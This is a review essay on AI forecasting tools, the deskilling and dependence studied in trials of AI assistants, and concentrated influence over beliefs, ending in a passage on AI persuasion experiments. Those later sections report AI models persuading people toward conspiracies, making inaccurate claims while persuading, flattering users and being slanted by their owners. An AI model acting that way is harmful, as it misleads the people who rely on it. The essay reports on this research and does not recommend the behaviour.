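In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight uses vitamin D to make the same point. People with high vitamin D levels die less often, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that vitamin D itself might reduce the risk a little. Dynomight was criticising futarchy, a proposal to choose policies by comparing prices in conditional prediction markets, but a bot that gives accurate conditional forecasts has the same flaw. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* traces the objection back to 2015, before there were good AI forecasters.

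The company could fix the problem by tossing a coin each month to decide whether to advertise, because strong and weak months would then be equally common with and without advertising. A government can't toss a coin to decide whether to go to war or adopt a constitution. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* suggests committing in advance to let the market price determine the decision, which few governments would accept.

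Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposed a simpler remedy in mid-2026. A bot has no money at stake, so a user can just tell it to estimate the effect of the action. FutureSearch added this option after he sent it a draft of his essay. The estimates are hard to grade, because a company deciding whether to advertise in March sees only the outcome of the choice it makes. A bot's record on ordinary forecasts is therefore only indirect evidence that its causal estimates are accurate.

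### Questions that machines write and settle

Bots need far more practice questions than people have time to write. In his August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden described how future systems might learn, depending on how far ahead they look:

- **Days ahead.** AIs write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, other AIs forecast the answers, and others read the paper and score them. With so much data, a model can learn rules of thumb that nobody could put into words.
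- **One to twelve months ahead.** There is less data, so developers tell different systems to reason in different ways, check that they do, and teach later models whatever worked best.
- **More than a year ahead.** There are no outcomes to train on, so people have to judge the reasoning. They use the medium-range results to decide what to reward.

Finnveden wanted people to be able to understand the lessons drawn from medium-range forecasting. A lesson such as "arguments from analogy tend to work badly" might still hold for a forecast about 2050, but nobody could tell whether a mysterious 100,000-word prompt would still work. He also wanted testers to build deliberately misleading forecasters and see whether people with AI advice noticed that they were being misled.

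His main doubt about machine-written questions was whether models were good enough yet. A little over a year later they largely were. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe FutureSearch's system:

1. An agent reads a news article or a company forecast, searches the web and proposes up to seven rough questions.
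2. Another agent gives each question exact rules for deciding the answer.
3. Further agents reject questions that are poor, ambiguous or hard to check.
4. After the closing date, three agents look up what happened, and a fourth, using a different model, steps in if they disagree.

The system drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499. An expert checked 100 of them and found three that had no valid answer, and Bosse and colleagues estimate from this that about 96% are sound. By comparison, Metaculus has historically had to cancel about 8% of its human-written questions. The software settled four of the 100 checked questions incorrectly.

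Sound questions aren't always worth asking. When outside forecasters rated 149 of them, they accepted about three-quarters and dismissed 17% as trivial or uninteresting.

News from after a model's training data ends can also supply questions for training. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated questions from about 248,000 articles published between June 2023 and April 2025, then discarded 93% of them. The remaining 52,183 usually had a name or a place as the answer. When they left in questions whose wording gave away the answer, training made the model worse at forecasting. After they removed those questions, training made an 8-billion-parameter model competitive with much larger commercial ones.

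Most of this practice is on short-range questions. FutureSearch's questions all closed within about three months of being written. In the question set for *AlphaBet* (2026), another system that trains forecasting agents, the median forecast horizon is only 6 to 10 days.

### Testing methods on a past the model has not seen

To study longer forecasts, Finnveden proposed training a capable model without any data from the last 3, 30 or even 300 years. Researchers could then ask it to forecast events whose outcomes they already know, and see which ways of reasoning work. For example, they could score 30-year forecasts right away if the model's data stopped in 1996.

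Developers would first have to date the training text. Finnveden suggested looking for each page in archived copies of the web, reading its metadata or having a model guess its age. Dating a page too early is the worse error because it can show the model later events, while dating it too late only loses a little data. He also suggested training on text in date order and saving a copy of the model as it reached each year. Developers would have to commit to this before an expensive training run, so he wanted small trials first to see whether it made models less capable.

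Several groups have since trained models on past text alone. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built chat models with fixed cutoffs and treated their accuracy as a conservative lower bound on how well a model can forecast without leaks. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. In an early test of its foresight, they measured how improbable nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events were under the model. Improbability rose for events after the cutoff, especially in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, when asked about 2026, describes a world of steamships and railroads.

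Even so, talkie has learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced a similar leak in their own model to library records that date a journal by its first issue. A much later volume could therefore be mistaken for a pre-1913 text, and the model could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Developers' stated cutoffs can be wrong for modern models too. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that the US central bank documents in one open model's training data stop a year before the model's official cutoff.

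A bigger problem is these models' limited knowledge. Under a strict test, the 1913 model correctly recalled only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, and talkie recalled 34.5%. Levine and colleagues thought they could find enough old text to train a model that matched the original ChatGPT, but models of that generation were mediocre forecasters, and a method that helps a weak model may not help a strong one. Errors on historical questions are also correlated. A model that fails to predict the First World War will get hundreds of later questions wrong for the same reason, so thousands of questions about one century provide much less evidence than their number suggests.

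### Forecasts and scenarios on request

In February 2026, Forethought sketched "ambient superforecasting", software that anyone could use like a search engine. In its example, a user asks how good UK AI will be in two years. The software would suggest measurable versions of the question, such as how many British models will rank among the world's top fifty. It would then look up how often similar things have happened, search for news, and perhaps read the user's private documents. Its answer would include probabilities, an explanation of how the measurable question might differ from what the user meant, and a warning about subjects on which the software had a poor record.

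Alexander tried something close to this when he used FutureSearch's bot to estimate the probability that a new project against respiratory infections would succeed, which he defined as halving the rate of colds by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources, and put the probability at 7%. Preseen's bot gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the question. Alexander estimated that a team of superforecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. The cheap forecast was a fair substitute for an expert's on this question, though all three forecasts could be wrong.

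A single probability doesn't tell a government how a crisis might unfold. Forethought's "scenario planning on tap" would explore this by having software play a role-playing game hundreds of times:

1. The user describes a situation and a possible response, and settles any important details.
2. The software identifies the main people, organisations and forces involved.
3. At each step, a model chooses what each of them does, and a "game master" model decides what happens as a result.
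4. Another program compares all the runs, reports how often each outcome occurred and looks for the turning points.

Forethought's main concern was validation, since nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Any bias in the game master would affect everything that followed. For example, suppose an alliance really has a 30% chance of collapsing, but the game master's judgements make it collapse 60% of the time. After 1,000 runs the software would report about 60%, with a margin of error of only 3 points, and more runs would shrink that margin without bringing the estimate closer to 30%.

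Forethought replied that even an unvalidated tool could make people consider more possibilities. A reader with scenario-planning experience, commenting on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, feared that it could make them consider fewer. The reader thought that most of the value of scenario planning comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future, and that if software generated four options instead, there might be nobody with local knowledge present to suggest a fifth.

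### Scoring public figures

Pundits rarely face consequences for bold predictions that turn out wrong. In December 2025, Forethought proposed "reliability tracking" to change this. Software would collect a public figure's past statements and sort a sample of them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would compare the factual claims with primary sources, the predictions with events and the promises with what the person did. A browser would display a rating for each type and warn readers about people with poor records. Readers could inspect or adjust the method.

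Forethought estimated that one person's record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, depending on how many claims the software checked and how thoroughly. The cost per reader would be low if many readers shared the result.

Vague statements are harder to score. Forethought's best guess was to average over the plausible meanings. Suppose a minister says that crime will soon come down. Recorded crime then falls, violent crime rises, and fewer people say in surveys that they have been victims. If the software gives recorded crime a weight of 0.5, violent crime 0.3 and the surveys 0.2, the minister scores 0.7. If it gives violent crime 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the score is 0.4. The minister's supporters and opponents would therefore have reason to prefer different weights.

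Forethought suggested letting readers choose which sources to trust on controversial subjects. This might make the tool acceptable to more people, but it would also let each side see its own politicians rated as reliable. Politicians could improve their scores by saying only dull, safe things or by deleting old statements, so the tool would need to track how interesting their statements are and which ones they delete.

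People with poor ratings would have a strong incentive to attack the tool, set up a friendlier rival or sue. Forethought thought that publishing the method and presenting each rating only as the method's output would probably help with lawsuits, though less so if the software had attributed a statement to the wrong person. It suggested starting with narrower markets, such as investors who trade on what companies say or employers who want to know whose internal predictions deserve attention.

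### Why people might use AI forecasts when they ignored human ones

Finance was an early use for automated forecasts. FutureSearch runs a stock-picking tool, Stockfisher, based on long-term forecasts that include the 2030 and 2035 revenue of every company in the S&P 500. FutureSearch told Alexander that its portfolio was beating the stock market by 25%, which he noted could be luck. Cassi says that institutions buy its conditional forecasts. Coefficient Giving funded the development of talkie, but funding this research doesn't show that it uses AI forecasts to choose grants. Alexander wrote about government use of forecasts as something to hope for.

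Few organisations adopted human forecasting even though superforecasters had proven records, which is a discouraging precedent for automated forecasts. Finnveden guessed that forecasters' methods were useful, but not so useful that an outsider who used them could easily outcompete an experienced professional who didn't. Professionals could therefore carry on as before, and their habits changed slowly.

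He expected fewer obstacles for AI, because developers already measure it with numbers and don't have to persuade it to state probabilities and be scored. He also thought AI would eventually have so many advantages over human experts that organisations would have strong incentives to switch.

The second part of his reply depends on how much better AI can get. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be. If they are right, AI's main advantages will be price and speed. Those may be enough to persuade a trader, who soon loses money by ignoring a good forecast, but a minister can ignore one for years without personal consequences. Forethought also pointed out that someone inside an organisation has to risk their reputation on a new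 tool and may gain little from it.

Alexander's own reaction shows how hard it is to act on an unwelcome forecast. He asked the bots about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, a cause his movement had committed its money and energy to. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. He decided that the bots probably weren't good at this kind of question. He may well be right, but people could dismiss any forecast they dislike for the same reason.

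### Distant and badly posed questions

A good record over months can hide errors that matter over decades. Suppose a disaster has a 0.5% chance of happening each month, and a bot forecasts 0.1%. On a one-month question, this error worsens the bot's expected Brier score by (0.005 − 0.001)² = 0.000016, which is too small to detect in any realistic contest. Over 20 years, if the monthly chance stays the same, the disaster has a 70% chance of happening, but the bot's monthly forecast implies 21%.

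Forethought warned that epistemic misalignment could also affect very long-run forecasts, whose answers will arrive too late to help. Stockfisher's users face a mild version of this problem because they must decide whether to trust a revenue forecast for 2035 long before anyone can score it.

Important questions are also hard to write in a form that can be scored. For example, a question about halving the rate of colds could refer to the number of colds or the number of people who catch one. According to FutureSearch's bot, the US doesn't routinely count colds across the population, so it might be impossible to tell whether the rate had halved. FutureSearch's own question-writing system would probably have rejected this question, because it kept only those that its checking agent rated as very certain to be resolvable by software. A fair test needs such a filter, but the filter favours questions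 about court dates and official statistics over questions such as whether a reform made people freer.

### When a forecast changes the event

A forecast that people trust can affect what happens. If a respected bot says that a bank may fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make failure more likely. Suppose the bank has a 5% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a probability *q* raises the chance to

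0.05 + *t* × *q*

where *t* measures how strongly depositors react. An honest forecaster has to publish a number that is still right after people have read it, which means *q* = 0.05 / (1 − *t*). If depositors barely react and *t* is 0.1, the answer is 5.6%. If *t* is 0.8, it is 25%. The forecaster who publishes 25% will be well calibrated, so a good track record would not reveal that the forecast itself had made the bank five times as likely to fail.

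Forethought replied, in a footnote to its April 2026 article, that AI forecasters would have to be "very trusted indeed" before this became a serious issue, leaving plenty of time to work out what to do. The bank example supports that claim for the general public, since the effect is tiny when trust is low. But some events depend on only a few people. If the philanthropists behind the project on colds believed the 7% forecast and withdrew their money, they would make the forecast more accurate, whatever everyone else thought of AI. They would do better to ask for two forecasts, one assuming they fund the project and one assuming they don't.

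## Dependence on AI and designs that preserve skill

Someone who can buy a forecast for a few dollars has less reason to work out their own. Buying one is often sensible, but people learn to forecast by practicing, and a person who stops may eventually be unable to tell a good forecast from a bad one. Forethought's April 2026 article listed "epistemic dependency" among the risks of better AI tools, meaning that people who rely on the tools gradually lose their ability to reason critically, which makes the other risks worse.

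### Offloading, overreliance, deskilling and dependence

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to an external aid, such as a calculator or a shopping list. Overreliance means following an AI's advice when the advice is wrong. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) defines deskilling as either a fall in the skill that a task requires or the gradual erosion of a person's ability to do the task independently. This section uses the second meaning. Epistemic dependence means relying on a source so much that one can no longer check it or do without it.

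A doctor who reads chest scans could experience each of these without the others:

- She offloads when she finds a small lump in a lung and lets software measure it. The measurement is right, she could check it, and she measures enough lumps by hand to stay in practice.
- She over-relies when she reads a scan herself, sees a suspicious shadow, and then accepts the software's mistaken verdict that the scan is clear. She did all the work and still has all her skill.
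- She loses skill when she spends five years managing the department and comes back less accurate. Software had nothing to do with it.
- She becomes dependent when new software predicts which lumps will turn cancerous from patterns that no person can see. The predictions are accurate and no doctor ever had this skill, so she has neither followed bad advice nor lost an ability. But she can't check the predictions, and once the hospital plans treatment around them, she can't do without them.

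*Ontological deskilling* describes a common account in which doctors who delegate a task to machines get fewer chances to practice it and learn from correction, so their skill weakens. This makes them worse at catching the software's mistakes. Trainees have a different problem. They may never acquire the skill in the first place, and most of the controlled trials are about this failure to learn.

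### Trials that take the assistant away

In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey practised mathematics in one of three ways. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave one group only textbooks and notes. Another group used GPT Base, a chat assistant much like ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

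Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that GPT Base users solved 48% more practice problems than the textbook group but did 17% worse on an exam without AI. GPT Tutor users solved 127% more practice problems but did no better on the exam than students who had practised alone, according to The Hechinger Report. Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch".

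Judged only by practice scores, both assistants would have looked successful. The trial is large and randomised, so it is good evidence that GPT Base caused the lower exam results. But it covers only one school and a few lessons, so it can't show what years of use would do. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found that students scored far higher on assignments with AI available than on supervised exams without it, but assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so comparing them can't isolate the long-term effects of AI either.

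Adults learning at work show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% for the assisted group and 67% for the other.

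The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test whether someone can work out why code fails. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks (a median of three, compared with one) and had to fix them alone. The assisted group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing messages to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assisted programmers by how they had used the assistant:

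| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
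| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the people who asked good questions may have been better learners. The quiz also came right after the tasks, and nobody needed Trio for their job. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents leave people less to do.

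AI help can reduce people's persistence and unaided performance after only 10 to 15 minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar that already had the answers. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and they faced three more problems alone. They solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked without AI throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

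That gap is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the first 12 problems, but AI helped weak participants pass this test. The analysis kept 185 of the 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of the 163 in the unaided group, which probably left the unaided group with fewer people who struggled with fractions. The second trial based exclusions on a test that everyone took before the AI was available. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third trial, on reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points (76% against 89%), and the AI group skipped more.

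The second and third trials are sound evidence of a short-term effect. They don't show how long it lasts, because the test followed immediately, or why it happens. The unaided group had practiced more, and the aided group may have been annoyed to lose the sidebar. Participants also lost no money by giving up, because their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

AI can also help people learn. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people working on mathematics to get hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, though its gains didn't differ significantly from those of the group given human-written hints. In this design, learners never chat with an AI, so they can't ask it for the answer.

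A longer trial followed students through a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All of them had an AI tutor, and for half of them an algorithm also adjusted the difficulty of each problem to their performance. According to the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, this half scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam. Some estimates equate that to six to nine months of extra learning. The result is evidence for adjusting difficulty to each student, but not for AI tutoring over ordinary teaching, because every student had the tutor.

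Better models don't seem to have changed these effects much so far. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many studies, found no significant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, possibly because the coursework rarely needed the stronger model. How students used the assistant made a much larger difference in the Turkish trial, where both versions of the assistant ran on GPT-4.

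### Experienced doctors after three months with AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, but switched it off on some days.

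Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, before and after the doctors began using AI software. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. This fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, nearly doubling the number of procedures. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, doctors would have found fewer even without losing any skill.

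One of the study's figures gives some support to that explanation. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before they started using it. If the software helps, the rate should have risen, unless the patients had changed or the doctors had become worse even with help. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per patient was almost identical in the two periods.

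Budzyń and colleagues instead use the same numbers to question earlier randomised trials, which compared doctors using such software with doctors working without it and found that the software raises detection. If doctors who regularly use the software become less attentive on days without it, those trials exaggerated its benefit.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, and treats that result as an early signal. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the software would distinguish loss of skill from a change in patients.

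### Surveys and records of conversations

Two 2025 papers that often come up in arguments about AI and thinking provide weaker evidence. *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Kosmyna and colleagues, is about people who wrote essays with an AI assistant, and Liu and colleagues list it among studies limited by small samples. Lee and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers, who reported putting less mental effort into tasks when they used generative AI. A survey like this can't show that AI made anyone worse at thinking, because people may put less effort into easy tasks and also be more likely to use AI for them.

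Conversation records are more plentiful but don't include a test of skill. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to rate whether 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude could distort what users believed, take over their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. In one pattern, over 50 to 100 exchanges, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and sent the AI's messages almost word for word.

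Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Users gave a thumbs-up to the moderate and severe cases more often than to conversations in general, which fits the finding that people like being flattered. Such cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations with user feedback, but the kinds of people leaving feedback may also have changed.

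Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Exceptions included users who came back to say they regretted sending an AI-written message because "it wasn't me". The study is about disempowerment, which it deliberately separates from deskilling. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS has lost a skill but can still go where they want.

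### Designs that leave the thinking to the user

The trials suggest that an assistant harms learners most when it replaces their own effort. Designers have tried several ways to prevent this.

Giving hints before answers is the design with the best evidence, though mostly as a way to avoid harm. GPT Tutor avoided the damage that GPT Base did to exam results, but its users did no better than students with textbooks. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, the 27% of AI users who said they mainly wanted hints or clarification later solved 76% of the problems, almost the same as people who never had AI. The 61% who mainly wanted answers solved 65%. These people chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* studied AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students and also concluded that AI can support learning when its rules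 forbid it to give answers.

Another approach is to ask for the user's view first. A doctor could record her own reading of a scan before the software displays its marks. She would then practise on every scan, and the hospital could track her unaided accuracy and notice a decline. Shen and Tamkin cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues that found that "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept advice, can reduce overreliance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest trying them with doctors. However, a full reading takes up much of the time the software saves. The approach would also be hard to use in colonoscopy, where the doctor and the software examine the same live picture.

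Deliberate friction means making AI slightly less convenient, for instance with a delay or periods when it is unavailable. To preserve skill, the friction has to make people think. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who retyped the assistant's code took longer than those who pasted it, but did no better on the quiz.

After the colonoscopy study, experts recommended AI-free periods, according to The Decoder. But the Polish doctors in the study still did 648 of the 1,382 analyzed procedures (47%) without AI after the software arrived. If they really lost skill within three months despite that much unaided work, an occasional day without AI is unlikely to protect anyone. The remedy should address something else, such as attention, if lack of practice wasn't the cause.

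Commercial assistants now include study modes. Shen and Tamkin mention ChatGPT's Study Mode and the learning and explanatory modes in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. None of these trials tested those modes or followed people long enough to see whether they would keep using a mode that withholds answers.

The indirect evidence on whether people would keep using designs that preserve skill is discouraging. Most of Liu and colleagues' participants asked directly for answers, although the same assistant would have given hints. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. These were paid online workers with an incentive to finish quickly, but employees and students are often in a hurry too. Some of the programmers who used the assistant in Shen and Tamkin's study later said they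 felt "lazy" and wished they had paid more attention.

A school can require students to use a study mode, but someone at home can switch it off when it becomes tiresome. Forethought's proposed reflection scaffolding, which asks users questions as a coach would, would have the same problem. Liu and colleagues call such remedies "band-aids" and want developers to train assistants to optimize how well people perform without them. Developers would then have to measure users' unaided performance over months, as the trial in Taipei did, and accept lower user satisfaction in the meantime.

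### Which skills are worth preserving?

The argument for preserving skill is that people must be able to check AI, which requires practice that ordinary assistants take away. Shen and Tamkin apply this argument to software. Companies want engineers to supervise AI-written code, but the engineers who learned with AI were weakest at debugging, the skill they most need for supervision.

The trials reasonably support the claim that assistants take away practice, at least from people who ask for answers. The claim that checking needs practice applies more to some skills than others. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because they expect remembering exact syntax to matter less as AI tools spread. A supervisor still needs to be able to read code and notice what is wrong with it.

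Calculators are the usual counterexample. They took away most people's practice at long division without much harm. Someone who multiplies 40 by 30 on a calculator and sees 12,000 needs a rough sense of numbers to suspect a mistyped digit, but doesn't need the pencil-and-paper method. The comparison suggests preserving the skills that help people notice errors and allowing the others to decline.

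The calculator comparison is less reassuring about assistants in general. Unlike a calculator, which hardly ever makes a mistake of its own and does only one kind of work, an assistant makes mistakes that look like its correct answers, and people can also ask it whether they should trust it. Liu and colleagues add that children need to master fractions before they can learn algebra, even if a machine will always be there to do the fractions. The comparison therefore works best for adults who have already learned the basics.

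A harder case is AI that is more accurate than the person checking it. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* points to a growing number of publications in which AI, or doctors assisted by it, outperform doctors alone. Suppose software reads 1,000 scans as "cancer" or "clear" and gets 50 wrong. A doctor reviews them all, catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overrules 1% of the correct readings. She corrects 20 errors and introduces about 10, so her check helps. If her skill fades and she catches only 10% of the errors, she corrects 5 and still introduces about 10, so patients would be better off without her check.

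In general, if the software's error rate is *e*, the doctor catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrules a share *f* of its correct readings, her check helps only when

*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

If the AI misreads 5% of scans, a doctor checking its readings must be at least 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong reading as a correct one to avoid lowering accuracy. If the error rate falls to 1%, she must be at least 99 times as likely. Out of 1,000 scans, the doctor who caught 40% of the errors would then correct 4 readings and make about 10 correct ones wrong, although her own skill hadn't changed. Better models therefore make it harder for a person to improve accuracy by checking each answer.

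This weakens the argument for keeping every user in practice, but people still have to establish that the AI is more accurate. A hospital can compare the software's readings of scans with later biopsies, and a few experts can look for kinds of patient on whom it fails. There is no comparable test for whether a tax is fair or which risks a government should worry about, so nobody can show that the AI is the better judge of these questions, and people have more reason to keep practising their own judgement.

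Hospitals would also have to find those few experts. Today's experienced doctors learned to read scans before the software existed, and they may keep that skill through several years of using it. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* warns that overreliance could harm early-career doctors most, since they may never acquire the skill. A hospital that lets software do its trainees' reading might not notice a problem until the older doctors retire. The case for hints, first attempts and AI-free work is therefore strongest in training, where teachers can also require them.

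## Concentrated influence over what people believe

Epistemic influence is concentrated when a few organisations or AI systems shape the beliefs of very many people. The same thing would happen on a smaller scale in a hospital if no doctor could read a scan unaided, because one piece of software would determine what everyone there believed about it. With 1.2 billion people using ChatGPT every week, influence could become concentrated without anyone planning it.

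"Concentrated influence over what people believe" covers four different things. Persuasive power is the ability to change people's minds. Sameness of answers means people who consult the same few models get the same replies, including the same mistakes. Owner slanting happens when whoever controls a model deliberately makes it favour a position. A group has an information advantage when it keeps the best tools to itself and understands events better than everyone else.

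In a referendum on nuclear power, a campaign whose chatbot wins voters over has persuasive power. If millions of voters ask one assistant what a reactor costs and get the same outdated figure, the harm comes from their all sharing the same error, even though nobody tried to sway them. If the assistant's owner holds shares in a reactor company and tells it to play down accidents, the owner is slanting it. A trader whose private forecaster predicts the result has an information advantage but doesn't change anyone's mind, though the trader could spend the profits on a later campaign.

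### Two early warnings

In *Persuasion Tools*, published a few months after GPT-3 appeared, Kokotajlo (2020) imagined chatbots with millions of daily users, which their owners could retrain to promote a government or an ideology. He expected ideological groups to use such tools to recruit people and keep members loyal. The largest groups would have the most money and data, and their tools would improve with use, so he thought the world would probably end up with fewer, stronger ideologies. He expected advertisers, scammers and authoritarian governments to benefit too.

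The essay, which the Center on Long-Term Risk also published, was openly speculative. Kokotajlo expected gradual progress and better defences, and gave a 5% chance that the problem mattered more than misaligned AI. He thought it possible but unlikely that the truth would win if every side had equally good tools, because two decades of widespread internet use did not seem to have had that effect.

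Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, drew heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas. She doubted that a short conversation with an untrusted stranger could change much, because people who were easy to manipulate would have fared badly in human evolution. She worried more about long relationships. An assistant might earn someone's trust by being reliably right about daily matters they can check, and they might then trust it on matters they can't. Eventually it would summarise all their news, and they would be locked in to the product. She gave a 30% chance that such an assistant would be technically possible well before AI could plan strategically over long periods, but called her numbers "very made-up".

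### How well AI persuades

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported an encouraging result from an early large experiment. GPT-4 Turbo talked to 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory and tailored its evidence to each person. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI could talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them, although debunking produced large changes in belief more often and later corrections undid the damage. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try. These safeguards work only if the company or person running the model chooses to use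 them.

The largest study of AI persuasion in politics is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Those in the treatment groups then spent an average of about nine minutes talking to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and everyone rated the statement again. The table shows how much different changes to the AI increased its persuasive effect.

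| Change to the AI | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A newer GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training | 3.50 |
| Open models with a second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Tailoring to the individual | 0.43 |

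These results suggest that persuasive power would be hard to monopolise, because it does not depend mainly on model size, which only the richest companies can afford. The reply-picking method raised a small open model, which people can run on their own hardware, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The 2025 team trained its reply-picker on 56,283 chats, far fewer than the 30 million ten-minute practice chats that Barnes had calculated $100 million would buy.

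In these results, the models were most persuasive when they packed conversations with factual claims. This contradicts a common picture of AI persuasion. Barnes expected AI to rely on rhetorical flourish and faked empathy, and Kokotajlo imagined tactics refined on millions of similar people. The finding is mildly reassuring, because outsiders can check claims more easily than they can detect a hidden psychological trick.

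However, only 81% of the claims across the experiments were accurate, and the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to rely on information. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of features would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. Telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

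### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants chatted by text with an AI or a human about one of ten British policy issues. The table gives the shift in opinion compared with a neutral chat. AI shifted opinion by 13 to 14 points, depending on the experiment.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
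|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

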